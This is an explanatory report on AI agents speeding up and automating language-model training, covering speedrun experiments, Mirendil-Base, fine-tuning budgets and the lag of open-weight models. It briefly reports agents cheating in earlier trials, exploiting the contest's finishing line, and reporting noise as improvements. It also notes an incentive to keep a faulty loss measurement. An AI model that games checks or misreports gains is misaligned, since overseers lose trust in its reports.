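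g(x) = x / 2,500

An agent with a horizon of $3,300, for example, finds an improvement of about 1.3% after spending that much, and a person would need to spend the same amount to match it.

METR ran each of six models once, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, about $3,300, and GPT-5.5's was about $2,300. Their final programs were roughly 1.5% and 1% faster than the starting point, about the gain from one or two human records.

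GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the oldest of the six, had horizons of zero. When METR timed their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the original, although both agents had appeared to make progress. Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest reading will eventually record an improvement that isn't real. A builder who lets an agent tune a model overnight can be misled in the same way unless someone repeats the measurement.

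METR also asked the person who maintains the contest to judge the changes. These are some of the larger ones, with METR's estimate of each gain:

| Model | Change | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share for the final stage on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Attention looks back less far in the final stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
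| Opus 4.8 | Training continues past the planned end until the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject: brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Final test uses an average of the output layer's recent parameters | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Part of each layer stops learning when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject: brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster code for feeding text to the GPUs | 0.4% | Good |

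The two rejected changes exploit the contest's exact finishing line and would be of little use in training a model for another purpose. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading best and called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 versions, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

In earlier trials, agents had tried to cheat outright. METR therefore moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit, and added a check that the model started untrained. Without such protection, a builder has to rely on the agent's own report of how good the model is.

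The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumption that a 1% improvement costs a person $2,500. If it costs only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400, more than METR spent on the run. The $2,500 may be too low, because METR left out another 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. It also left out the contributors' GPU costs, though these were only about $3,000 to $4,000 each for all their records. For most of the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the bill. Counting the contributors' extra hours and GPU costs would lengthen the agents' horizons. On the other hand, the horizons give the agents full credit for the brittle changes.

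None of this changes the larger finding. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, and these agents found little more after spending a few thousand dollars.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Newer models did much better in August. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track. This time the agents had no internet access and no human suggestions. They started from a tuned recipe that needs 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The best human entry at the time had a claimed count of 2,600 steps, 690 fewer.

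The company usually ran each model at least three times for about a day, then continued the most promising run. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose, and the average had to beat the target by a set margin. A selection of the results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
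| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is partly due to its longer run. After one day the two were 35 steps apart, less than the 54 steps that typically separate two runs of the same model at that point. The gap between either model and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance. Fable 5's run used about 1,700 GPU-hours, which would cost around $5,000 even at the H100's price, excluding any charge for the model itself.

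Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the stronger ones gained more from them because they ran better experiments. A weak model would drop an idea after one test showed no gain, or attribute a crash in its own code to the idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of its own scaling errors. The best models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and retried failed ideas whenever the recipe had changed. After each accepted change, they also checked whether the older parts still helped, which the agents in the May experiment had rarely done. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

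The company's instructions slightly overestimated the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on this figure, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. That variation is smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows this can detect smaller differences between two recipes for the same money by comparing them on one seed.

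Hugging Face's engineers used a lot of computing time to acquire this kind of judgement, and the best agents now have a good deal of it. The test also makes older results look out of date. GPT-5.5, one of METR's two best models in July, closed 8% of the gap here, and Fable 5 closed ten times as much. Other models have since clearly passed those behind the 9.3% from *NanoGPT-Bench* and METR's horizons of up to $3,300, but the scores come from different tracks and should not be converted into one another. For instance, Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17% on the optimizer track, where the baseline left many known ideas to apply, while METR's price of $2,500 per 1% applies to a recipe that already included two years of improvements.

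Prime Intellect's finding that none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method did hold up. All the winning ingredients resembled published ones. This surprised the company, which couldn't tell whether the cause was a limit of the models or a contest that rewards small, safe steps.

### Invention and large gains outside the speedrun

*A-Train* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) gave a single agent, Claude Code, 20 hours of working time to make a training program faster. The agent could change both the learning method and the low-level code. The programs in the study fine-tune existing models instead of pretraining new ones, but the two kinds of training use many of the same components.

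On one data-center GPU, the agent's program fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on coding examples in 229 seconds. A standard program built with Hugging Face's library, with carefully tuned settings, took 3,224 seconds to reach the same quality, 14 times as long. In the main tests, which used data the agent had not seen during its search, the speedups ranged from 3.77 to 14.10 times across four combinations of model and hardware.

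The agent also invented methods, including one that reduces the error in 4-bit arithmetic. This arithmetic is fast but can represent very few values, so the hardware stores numbers in groups of 16, each with a shared scale. If one token in a group has a very large gradient, the scale has to be large enough to fit it, and the other 15 get rounded to almost nothing. In this program that produced an error of 25%. But the gradient for a layer's parameters is a sum over tokens, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. The agent therefore sorted the tokens by gradient size before grouping them, so that large gradients shared a scale with other large ones. The error fell to 9.3%.

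This is a clever piece of engineering, and it is evidence that agents can do more than tune settings. It is a more modest invention than a new optimizer like Muon, however, and the agent was allowed to rewrite everything down to the arithmetic. Prime Intellect's agents could change only the optimizer and a few settings, so they had less room to produce anything new.

Much of the difference between the 14-fold speedup and the 1.5% speedup comes from the code the agents started with. Part of the 14-fold speedup came from removing padding, the filler that a general-purpose program adds to make texts equal in length. Torchtitan, a more specialized training framework, was already four times as fast as the Hugging Face program. The speedrun's contestants had made gains of this sort long before METR tested its agents. A beginner's training code is probably closer to the slow program than to the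 speedrun record, so an agent could speed it up by far more than METR measured.

Code specialized for one model can crash or run slowly on others. The program that ran 14 times faster on one model crashed before its first step on two others. Another program, which the agent designed to adapt to new models, ran on one unfamiliar design at about a third of the speed of the plain version, because its safety check had correctly switched off an optimization that would have corrupted the training. Checking the agent's work in the 14-times case also used 23 GPU-hours, and it takes 28 similar runs to save that much, so someone who trains one model once would lose time.

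### What a person with $50 needs

The same arithmetic applies to pretraining a small model, where an 11% speedup saves about $5 on a $48 nanochat run. No individual would pay for hundreds of experiments to save $5, but Karpathy did the search once and published the result, so everyone who downloads nanochat gets the speedup without running an agent. Individuals benefit from agents' tuning ability mainly through shared code.

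An individual builder mostly needs to get a known recipe running on suitable text, without hidden faults. The contests can't measure whether an agent can do this, because each agent starts with a working program, text that someone else has prepared, and a score for tracking its progress. Constantin had none of the three when he began. Keeping the text fixed also removes what may be the most valuable choice. The largest single gain on Karpathy's leaderboard came from switching to different web pages, and the autoresearch agent could not have made that change because it was not allowed to edit the file that handles the data.

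An experiment in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer to a beginner's situation. Recursive, a company that builds an automated research system, reported in June 2026 that the system had cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. It also tried the system on Karpathy's five-minute training task, which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had been working on together. For one trial, Recursive replaced Karpathy's well-tuned starting program with a plain transformer and a standard optimizer, much like what a student might write after finishing Raschka's book.

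The plain version scored 1.059 bits per byte. The system's search lowered this to 0.9344, slightly better than the 0.9372 of the group's best solution. Recursive points out that the underlying models may have already known many of the public techniques. That would make the result weaker evidence of discovery but more relevant to an individual, who doesn't need original ideas. An agent can evidently turn a basic working program into a modern training recipe if someone supplies the text, the test and enough computing time for the search.

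There is also scattered evidence that agents can find silent faults. Station discovered the setting that did nothing, and the agent in Chen and colleagues' study noticed, after changing the order of two attention calls, that gradients in an already accepted program were badly wrong. It traced the problem to a bug in Nvidia's software and fixed it. Both agents had a reliable measurement to work from. A faulty attention mask makes the measurement itself wrong, and an agent told to lower the loss would have an incentive to keep the fault.

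A direct test would give an agent an empty folder, a $100 budget and a request for the best small chatbot it can make, then score the chatbot on unseen questions. The agent would have to find and clean the text, choose a model size that fits the budget, notice its own mistakes and stop before the money ran out. Running the test with and without nanochat's code, and with people who can't program, would show how much expertise the agent supplies. None of the experiments above has this design. The result may hardly matter for a small English chatbot, since nanochat already reduces the job to one command. It matters more for models that no existing script can train. The best evidence for those comes from real projects such as Mirendil-Base, a model of more than 100 billion parameters whose pretraining one researcher directed with AI agents.

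## Mirendil-Base: one researcher, AI agents and under $10 million

In October 2026 Mirendil, a San Francisco startup of about 20 people, announced that one researcher and a group of AI agents had pretrained a large coding model in three and a half months. The agents started with an empty code repository, unlike those in the speedrun tests. The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, and the computing for the whole project cost less than $10 million.

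The company published its account under the title "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team". It also had a product to demonstrate, a platform called Lor. Mirendil (2026) says that hundreds of agents on Lor write code and run experiments for days at a time, and describes the platform as a way to bring this style of work to everyone else.

### Who did what

Under the project's rules, the researcher and the agents could not use an existing pretraining framework or inherit any code, according to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. They used general libraries such as PyTorch and Google's JAX, and looked at popular open-source projects as examples. The agents wrote the rest, including the model, the training algorithm, the data pipeline and the software that runs the training on many chips.

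Mirendil trained the model only on public text: code from GitHub, web pages and free datasets. It bought no data, used no synthetic text and avoided distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Mirendil-Base therefore didn't get its abilities from another model in the way the TinyStories models did. It probably couldn't avoid learning from some AI output, though, because AI wrote a good deal of the code on GitHub in 2026. The agents must also have run on other companies' models, because Mirendil-Base was Mirendil's first.

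According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the researcher set the direction, judged which findings were reliable and stepped in at critical points. The agents ran the experiments and worked out why runs had failed. Karpathy's autoresearch agent had more freedom because it chose its own changes, but it worked on a finished program.

Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, but that share is a poor measure of who contributed what. Mirendil attributes the model's efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture and faster low-level code for the chips. Changing one line that sets the data mixture can matter more than writing thousands of lines of other code. The agents' share would be above 99% whether they or the researcher had proposed such changes.

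### Predicting code from seven new repositories

Mirendil tested the model on seven outside code repositories that their owners published after its training, so it could not have memorized them. The test measures cross-entropy, the same loss that pretraining reduces, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = sum of −log₂(probability of each correct token) / number of bytes in the text

Like bits per character, this score can be compared across tokenizers. A program that guessed every byte at random would score 8. The scores come from EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). The last column converts them into the probability the model gives to a typical 40-character line.

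| Model | Type | Bits per byte | Probability of a typical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Post-trained | 0.193 | 1 in 210 |
| Mirendil-Base | Base | 0.222 | 1 in 470 |
| GLM-5.3 | Post-trained | 0.242 | 1 in 820 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Base | 0.243 | 1 in 840 |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | Base | 0.247 | 1 in 940 |

Second place is a strong result for a project with one researcher, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were post-trained. Post-training usually makes a model a little worse at predicting ordinary text, because it teaches the model to answer instead of continuing. 字母榜 therefore concludes that Kimi K3 is further ahead of Mirendil-Base than its score indicates, and by the same reasoning GLM-5.3 is probably not as far behind. The fairest comparisons are with the base models from DeepSeek and Nvidia, whose losses were about 9% and 11% higher than Mirendil-Base's.

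Even these comparisons favor Mirendil somewhat. Its model specializes in code, while DeepSeek's and Nvidia's also cover history, medicine and many human languages. Mirendil-Base may also have learned from more recent code, which would help on repositories this new. So the test supports the claim that it predicts new code better than these two models, but not that it is better in general.

These gaps in loss are larger than they look, because even a small reduction can take much more compute. Magic, another small AI company, trained a series of models with its own recipe, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, and tested them on a private code collection. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the loss falls from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194. One of these tenfold increases in compute improved the loss by 9%, about the size of Mirendil-Base's lead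 over DeepSeek's model. An improvement as large as Kimi K3's lead over Mirendil-Base took about a hundred times the compute. The recipes and test texts differ, so this only gives a sense of scale.

### Why a good score is not a finished assistant

Cross-entropy is an average over every byte, and most bytes in a program are easy to predict because they are indentation, closing brackets, or the rest of a variable name that has already appeared. But whether the program works can depend on a single hard-to-predict byte, such as the one that determines whether a loop uses "<" or "<=", and that byte has little effect on the average.

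The test also measures only how well the model predicts the next token when all the code before it is correct. A model that writes a program has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. It also has to understand the request, and a base model has not been trained to follow requests.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can produce working software. In ProgramBench, for example, an agent gets a compiled program with its documentation and must write software that behaves the same way. EconoTimes reports that in May none of nine models fully solved any of the 200 tasks. By October 22, Claude Opus 5.5 had fully solved 18.5% of them and almost solved others, which the leaderboard defines as passing at least 95% of the checks. A model that predicts code very well can still fail most of these tasks, and a bits-per-byte score doesn't show how well Mirendil-Base would do after post-training.

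Mirendil soon turned the base model into an assistant named Fern. The first version, Fern 0.1, had one short round of post-training, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). Fern can run commands, read the results and keep working until the tests pass. It accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, or nearly half a million lines of code, so a user can give it a large codebase along with days of an agent's logs. The company tested how well it handles long inputs with RULER, a standard test for this, and promised fuller results later.

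A model that can accept 10 million tokens may not reliably find the one relevant line among them, as MoveTheNeedle.news points out. Few people have been able to test this. Developers could apply for early access in October, and the company's site still listed Fern as "coming soon" in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

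Two larger base models were in training when Mirendil made its announcement. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, was about 80% done, and Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was about 19% done. 字母榜 reports that the XL model's score had already almost caught up with the Large model's. Mirendil expects its models to do part of the work on their successors. It says this is not yet fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build better AI systems without people.

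### How much training $10 million buys

Mirendil's budget sets a rough upper limit on the training compute. A large customer might rent H100s for $2.50 an hour, below the November price of $2.95. Hugging Face measured the lower of the two speeds below, and the higher is 40% of the H100's peak.

- $10 million ÷ $2.50 per hour = 4 million H100-hours
- 4 million hours × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁰ seconds
- 1.44 × 10¹⁰ seconds × 3.1 to 4.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 4.5 to 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations

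That is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 130,000 times the compute used to pretrain Karpathy's $100 chatbot. To use it all in three and a half months, the researcher would have needed about 1,600 H100s running day and night.

The final run must have used less than this, because the $10 million ceiling also covers the agents, the data processing and all the preliminary experiments. Hugging Face spent 37% of its GPU time for SmolLM3 on trials, debugging and a restart. With the same share, Mirendil would have had about 3 × 10²⁴ operations left for the final run.

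The agents' share is harder to guess, but EconoTimes describes another project that gives some idea. Resolution, an alignment research organization, had agents translate a famous result in geometry into about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable mathematics. The work took a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens, with a researcher intervening about 30 times. At that weekly rate, agents would cost about $2 million over three and a half months.

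Prices that other builders paid put the estimate in the right region, though with a wide margin:

| Basis | Operations per dollar | Operations for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at $2.50 an hour | 4.5–5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5–5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Magic's runs on GB200s | 3–4 × 10¹⁷ | 3–4 × 10²⁴ |
| Vergnes's run on eight B200s | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Magic's row uses the company's statement that about $0.5 million paid for half of GPT-3's training compute, and about $4 million for ten times as much. The last row comes from an individual: *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes writing a training framework in the evenings and then training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65.3 billion tokens in 43 hours. Vergnes paid only about $2.90 per B200-hour, and a small model on a single machine avoids most of the delays of linking hundreds of machines. A model of Mirendil-Base's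 size would be unlikely to get as much out of each dollar, so 1.5 × 10²⁵ is a generous limit.

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁴ operations are enough to train an ordinary model with about 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. A 500-billion-parameter model would need six times as much compute. If Mirendil-Base is near the top of its range, it is probably a mixture of experts, like the models in the comparison, because that design needs less compute for a model of the same size.

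Mirendil's result is unusual because one person and a set of agents went from nothing to a competitive recipe in a little over a hundred days. The low price does not set the project apart, since Magic matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on its own tests with a run that cost about $0.5 million, after a long period of improving its recipe.

### Fewer experts, or none?

Mirendil argues that the main limit used to be people, because a company that wanted a competitive model needed a team of specialists that took years to assemble. Now, it says, "the size of your team stops limiting what you can build". In the October report, the company named the new limits as compute, data and the judgement of the person directing the agents.

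字母榜 objects that the barrier has hardly come down. A large company or a newly funded startup can afford ten million dollars, but almost no individual or small team can. And not just any engineer could direct agents through a project like this. Mirendil's staff, who came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are among the most experienced in Silicon Valley.

The founders' careers support this. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta worked on Google's Gemini models before they moved to Anthropic. At Anthropic, according to their investor Kleiner Perkins, Neyshabur co-led a team that was trying to build an AI scientist, and Mehta started and led the work on automating AI research. Probably few people are better prepared to get useful research out of agents. Although nobody else was assigned to Mirendil-Base, its one researcher worked among such colleagues.

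Money was also less of a constraint than the $10 million suggests. Mirendil had raised $200 million by June, and in August it signed a cloud contract with Google worth more than $100 million, according to 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026). It raised another $1 billion in November. It could therefore afford a failed run, unlike someone who had borrowed $10 million for a single attempt.

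The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Mirendil also counts judgement and compute among the limits. The project is good evidence that one expert with agents can now do the work of a pretraining team. That matters a lot to a funded company, because good specialists are scarce and slow to hire. It changes the total cost less, because thirty people working for three and a half months at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the speedrun, would cost about $2.5 million. Pretraining specialists earn more than that, but even at twice the rate their wages would be about $5 million, half of a $10 million computing budget.

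Mirendil goes further than its evidence in suggesting that agents can replace the expert as well. According to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, the company expects teams in fields such as chip design, robotics and biomedicine to train their own base models even if they know little about pretraining. Mirendil-Base is not evidence of this, because a person who knew which results to trust was there throughout. In the speedrun, some agents dropped good ideas after one bad test or reported gains that were only noise. An expert can catch such errors, but a robotics engineer might miss them, and at this scale a missed error can waste a million dollars of computing before anyone sees a bad score.

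Lor could help settle the question, since the company wants such teams to use it. An informative trial would have groups with good data but no pretraining experience use Lor, without help from Mirendil's staff, to build a model too large for any public script. It would also have to count the groups that gave up.

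## Downloading and adapting a released model

A robotics team that wants its own model can download a released one and fine-tune it on the team's own examples, which costs less than pretraining. Someone with $100 can do the same, and for most purposes will get a far better model than they could train from scratch.

### Two ways to spend $100

A $100 training budget covers about one run of the original nanochat script, which produced a chatbot that did little better than guessing on MMLU. The recipe has since improved, so the same amount would now train a model somewhat better than GPT-2.

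Downloading a model is free, so the whole $100 can go toward running it. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026, is one of the strongest that fit on a single gaming GPU. At the November price, $100 rents an H100 to run it for 34 hours. Several companies also run the model and charge by the token. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists a price of $3 per million output tokens on its page *Qwen3.8 27B*, so $100 buys up to 33 million. The model uses many of those tokens to reason before it answers. An average task in Artificial Analysis' test suite costs $3.53, so $100 covers 28 tasks.

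People who already own a suitable GPU pay only for electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the memory they need with a simple sum:

memory = parameters + cache + overhead

At about 4 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 14.6 GB. Running the model also takes memory for a cache, which stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens so the program doesn't recompute them. Epoch AI allows 7.1 GB for the cache with a text of 8,000 tokens, plus 2.1 GB of overhead. The total of 23.8 GB just fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with 24 GB. Qwen3.8-27B needs less, because only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Based on the dimensions on its model card, that cache takes up about 0.3 GB for 8,000 tokens.

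Alibaba's Qwen team doesn't report MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval scores for this model, presumably because good models get nearly everything right on them. It reports 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The nanochat model would almost certainly score no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an older and much smaller download from 2024, has about as many parameters as the $100 nanochat model. By Alibaba's figures, it solves about half of GSM8K and 35% of HumanEval, compared with nanochat's 4.6% and 8.5%. Size can't explain that difference, but Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 1,600 times as many as the nanochat script uses.

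### How fine-tuning reuses someone else's pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from the downloaded parameters instead of random ones, so it needs little text. The model already has grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, and the new examples mostly teach it which of these to use and how to present the answer. By the usual formula, $100 of H100 time is enough to train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 230 million tokens. That is a fiftieth of nanochat's pretraining text and too little to train a useful model from random parameters, but more than many fine-tuning projects use.

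Memory is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. During ordinary training, the program stores a gradient and the optimizer's running averages along with each parameter, which adds up to about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs 112 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small correction to them. For a matrix of parameters W, the program uses

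W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains 26 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together contain 164,000, or 0.6% as many, and only these need gradients and running averages.

The examples have to come from somewhere, and a stronger model is often the cheapest source. In distillation, this stronger model is the teacher and the builder's model is the student. In the simplest version, the builder collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them as ordinary text. Venturella's Victorian gentleman learned to converse this way. A builder who can also see the teacher's probabilities can use a richer loss at each position:

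loss = −Σ q(token) × log p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "The kettle is", a teacher might give "hot" a probability of 0.5, "on" 0.2 and "boiling" 0.1. The student learns from all of these, whereas a written answer would show it only "hot". Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal the full list of probabilities, so low-cost projects mostly train on the teacher's written answers.

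### The cheap reasoning models of early 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model gets much better at math and science if it learns to write out long reasoning before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities. The same month, three academic projects reported that they had trained reasoning models for the price of a phone or less. The last column of the table gives the estimated cost of pretraining the starting model, at the speed and rental price used throughout.

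| Project | Starting model | Training | Advertised cost | Pretraining of the starting model (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (Berkeley) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ | Under $450 | $9 million |
| TinyZero (Berkeley) | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | Under $30 | $0.9 million |
| s1 (Stanford and others) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from a Google Gemini model | Under $50 | $9 million |

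Sky-T1 and s1 both used distillation. The s1 team collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $20 at the November price. To make the model reason for longer, the team had the program add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. The model would then often recheck its work and sometimes correct a mistake.

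TinyZero used reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to train a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program rewarded correct solutions, and the model learned to try several combinations and check them. This worked with starting models of 1.5 billion parameters or more, but a model with 0.5 billion just guessed and stopped. Reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, so it also depends on the starting model.

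The advertised costs covered only the final training, not the starting model. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Qwen2.5-14B at 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies about 18 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or $9 million of H100 time. That is roughly 450,000 times the cost of s1's fine-tuning. s1's price also left out training the teacher and the team's experiments. One experiment, a run on all 59,000 questions, took 394 GPU-hours and produced a model that did about as well as the one trained on 1,000.

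All three teams named their starting models, and it was mostly the press that presented the price of a fine-tuning run as the price of building a rival to o1. In Epoch AI's data, s1's starting model, Qwen2.5 32B, scores 47.0% on GPQA Diamond, s1 scores 59.6% and o1 scores 75.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the starting model accounts for almost two thirds of s1's lead over guessing. The projects showed that a strong model needs very few examples to start reasoning at length, which was useful to people with small budgets, but they did not show that anyone could create a strong model for $50.

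### Asking an agent to do the fine-tuning

AI researchers built Sky-T1, TinyZero and s1, but by the end of 2025 people could hand much of the routine work to a coding agent. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) presents a package of instructions and scripts that lets Claude Code and similar agents run fine-tuning on the company's rented GPUs. In the demonstration, the user asks Claude in one sentence to train Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, on a set of programming-contest problems. Claude checks the format of the data, picks a GPU that costs $0.75 an hour, and estimates that the job will take 20 minutes and cost 30 cents. It starts the job once the user approves.

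A full run costs $1 to $2 for models with under 1 billion parameters, $5 to $15 for 1 to 3 billion, and $15 to $40 for 3 to 7 billion. As a reader pointed out, Hugging Face's article contradicts itself on the size limit, first stating that the package handles models of up to 70 billion parameters and later that it is not suitable above 7 billion. A budget of $100 covers at least two full runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. Short trials make failures cheaper, and Hugging Face recommends a 50-cent trial before the full run because badly formatted data is the most common cause of failure.

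The Hugging Face article shows that an agent can carry out a fine-tuning run, and the company says this "isn't a toy demo". But the article gives no score for the finished model, so it is unclear whether the model solved more problems afterward.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, measured exactly that. They used PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent gets a small base model, one H20 (a slower data-center GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market) and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen benchmark. There are four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval and a set of medical conversations. The overall score is a weighted average, and the weight of each benchmark is proportional to

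1 / (score of the maker's assistant − score of the base model)

Benchmarks on which even the model's maker gained little from post-training therefore count for the most.

Yu and colleagues noticed that agents with only a command line made basic mistakes in handling the training data. They joined examples incorrectly to fill the model's input length, or used the wrong chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation). A wrong template is another fault that may produce no error message, because the model can learn the wrong format well and then do badly on the test.

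The researchers then wrote down what experienced people do and gave it to the agents as instructions and scripts. Each agent had to look at the benchmark's format before preparing data, use one fixed training program, and do a small trial run before a large one. After each evaluation it had to read 15 randomly chosen answers and judge whether the data, the training or the template was at fault. It also kept a log of what it had tried. Codex and OpenCode in the table are programs that let a model work as an agent.

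| Agent | Command line only | With the added expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The base models scored 7.5 without fine-tuning, and their makers' own assistants scored 51.1. GPT-5.4 in Codex closed 36% of that gap without instructions and 45% with them. The instructions raised the weaker DeepSeek model's score by about twice as many points, which suggests that GPT-5.4 already had some of the information in them.

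Skill doesn't explain the whole gap to the makers' assistants, since companies use far more computing than ten hours on one GPU. The smaller differences may be noise. With Gemma, one of the four base models, GPT-5.4 in Codex did slightly worse when given the added expertise. When the researchers removed only the part of the expertise about training, the score on one base model fell to 20.2, below the 26.7 that the agent had reached with no added expertise. It would be odd if most of the advice were worse than none, so chance probably has a large effect on individual results.

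The scores also overstate the gains in ability. Choosing data that resembled the benchmark and correcting the template were among the changes most often followed by an improvement. A model can score higher without knowing anything new if it learns to put its answer where the scoring program reads it. This matters less to someone with a real task, who wants the model to fit that task, but that person has to supply a test that reflects it.

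GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and agents improved so much in the speedrun between May and August that the newest ones would probably do better here too. Yu and colleagues also tried using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run at home, as the agent, but it performed poorly. At that time, someone who wanted good help fine-tuning a free model still had to use a much larger model, usually by paying a company for access.

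### How far released models trail the frontier

Models that people can download lag behind the best that companies offer, and several groups have estimated the delay in months. Most of the figures below appear in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings. The July figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

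| Published | Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on one gaming GPU, general tests | 6–12 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models of any size, general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models of any size, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
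| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models of any size, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

For the May estimate, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the number of days since that date, and the lags averaged four months.

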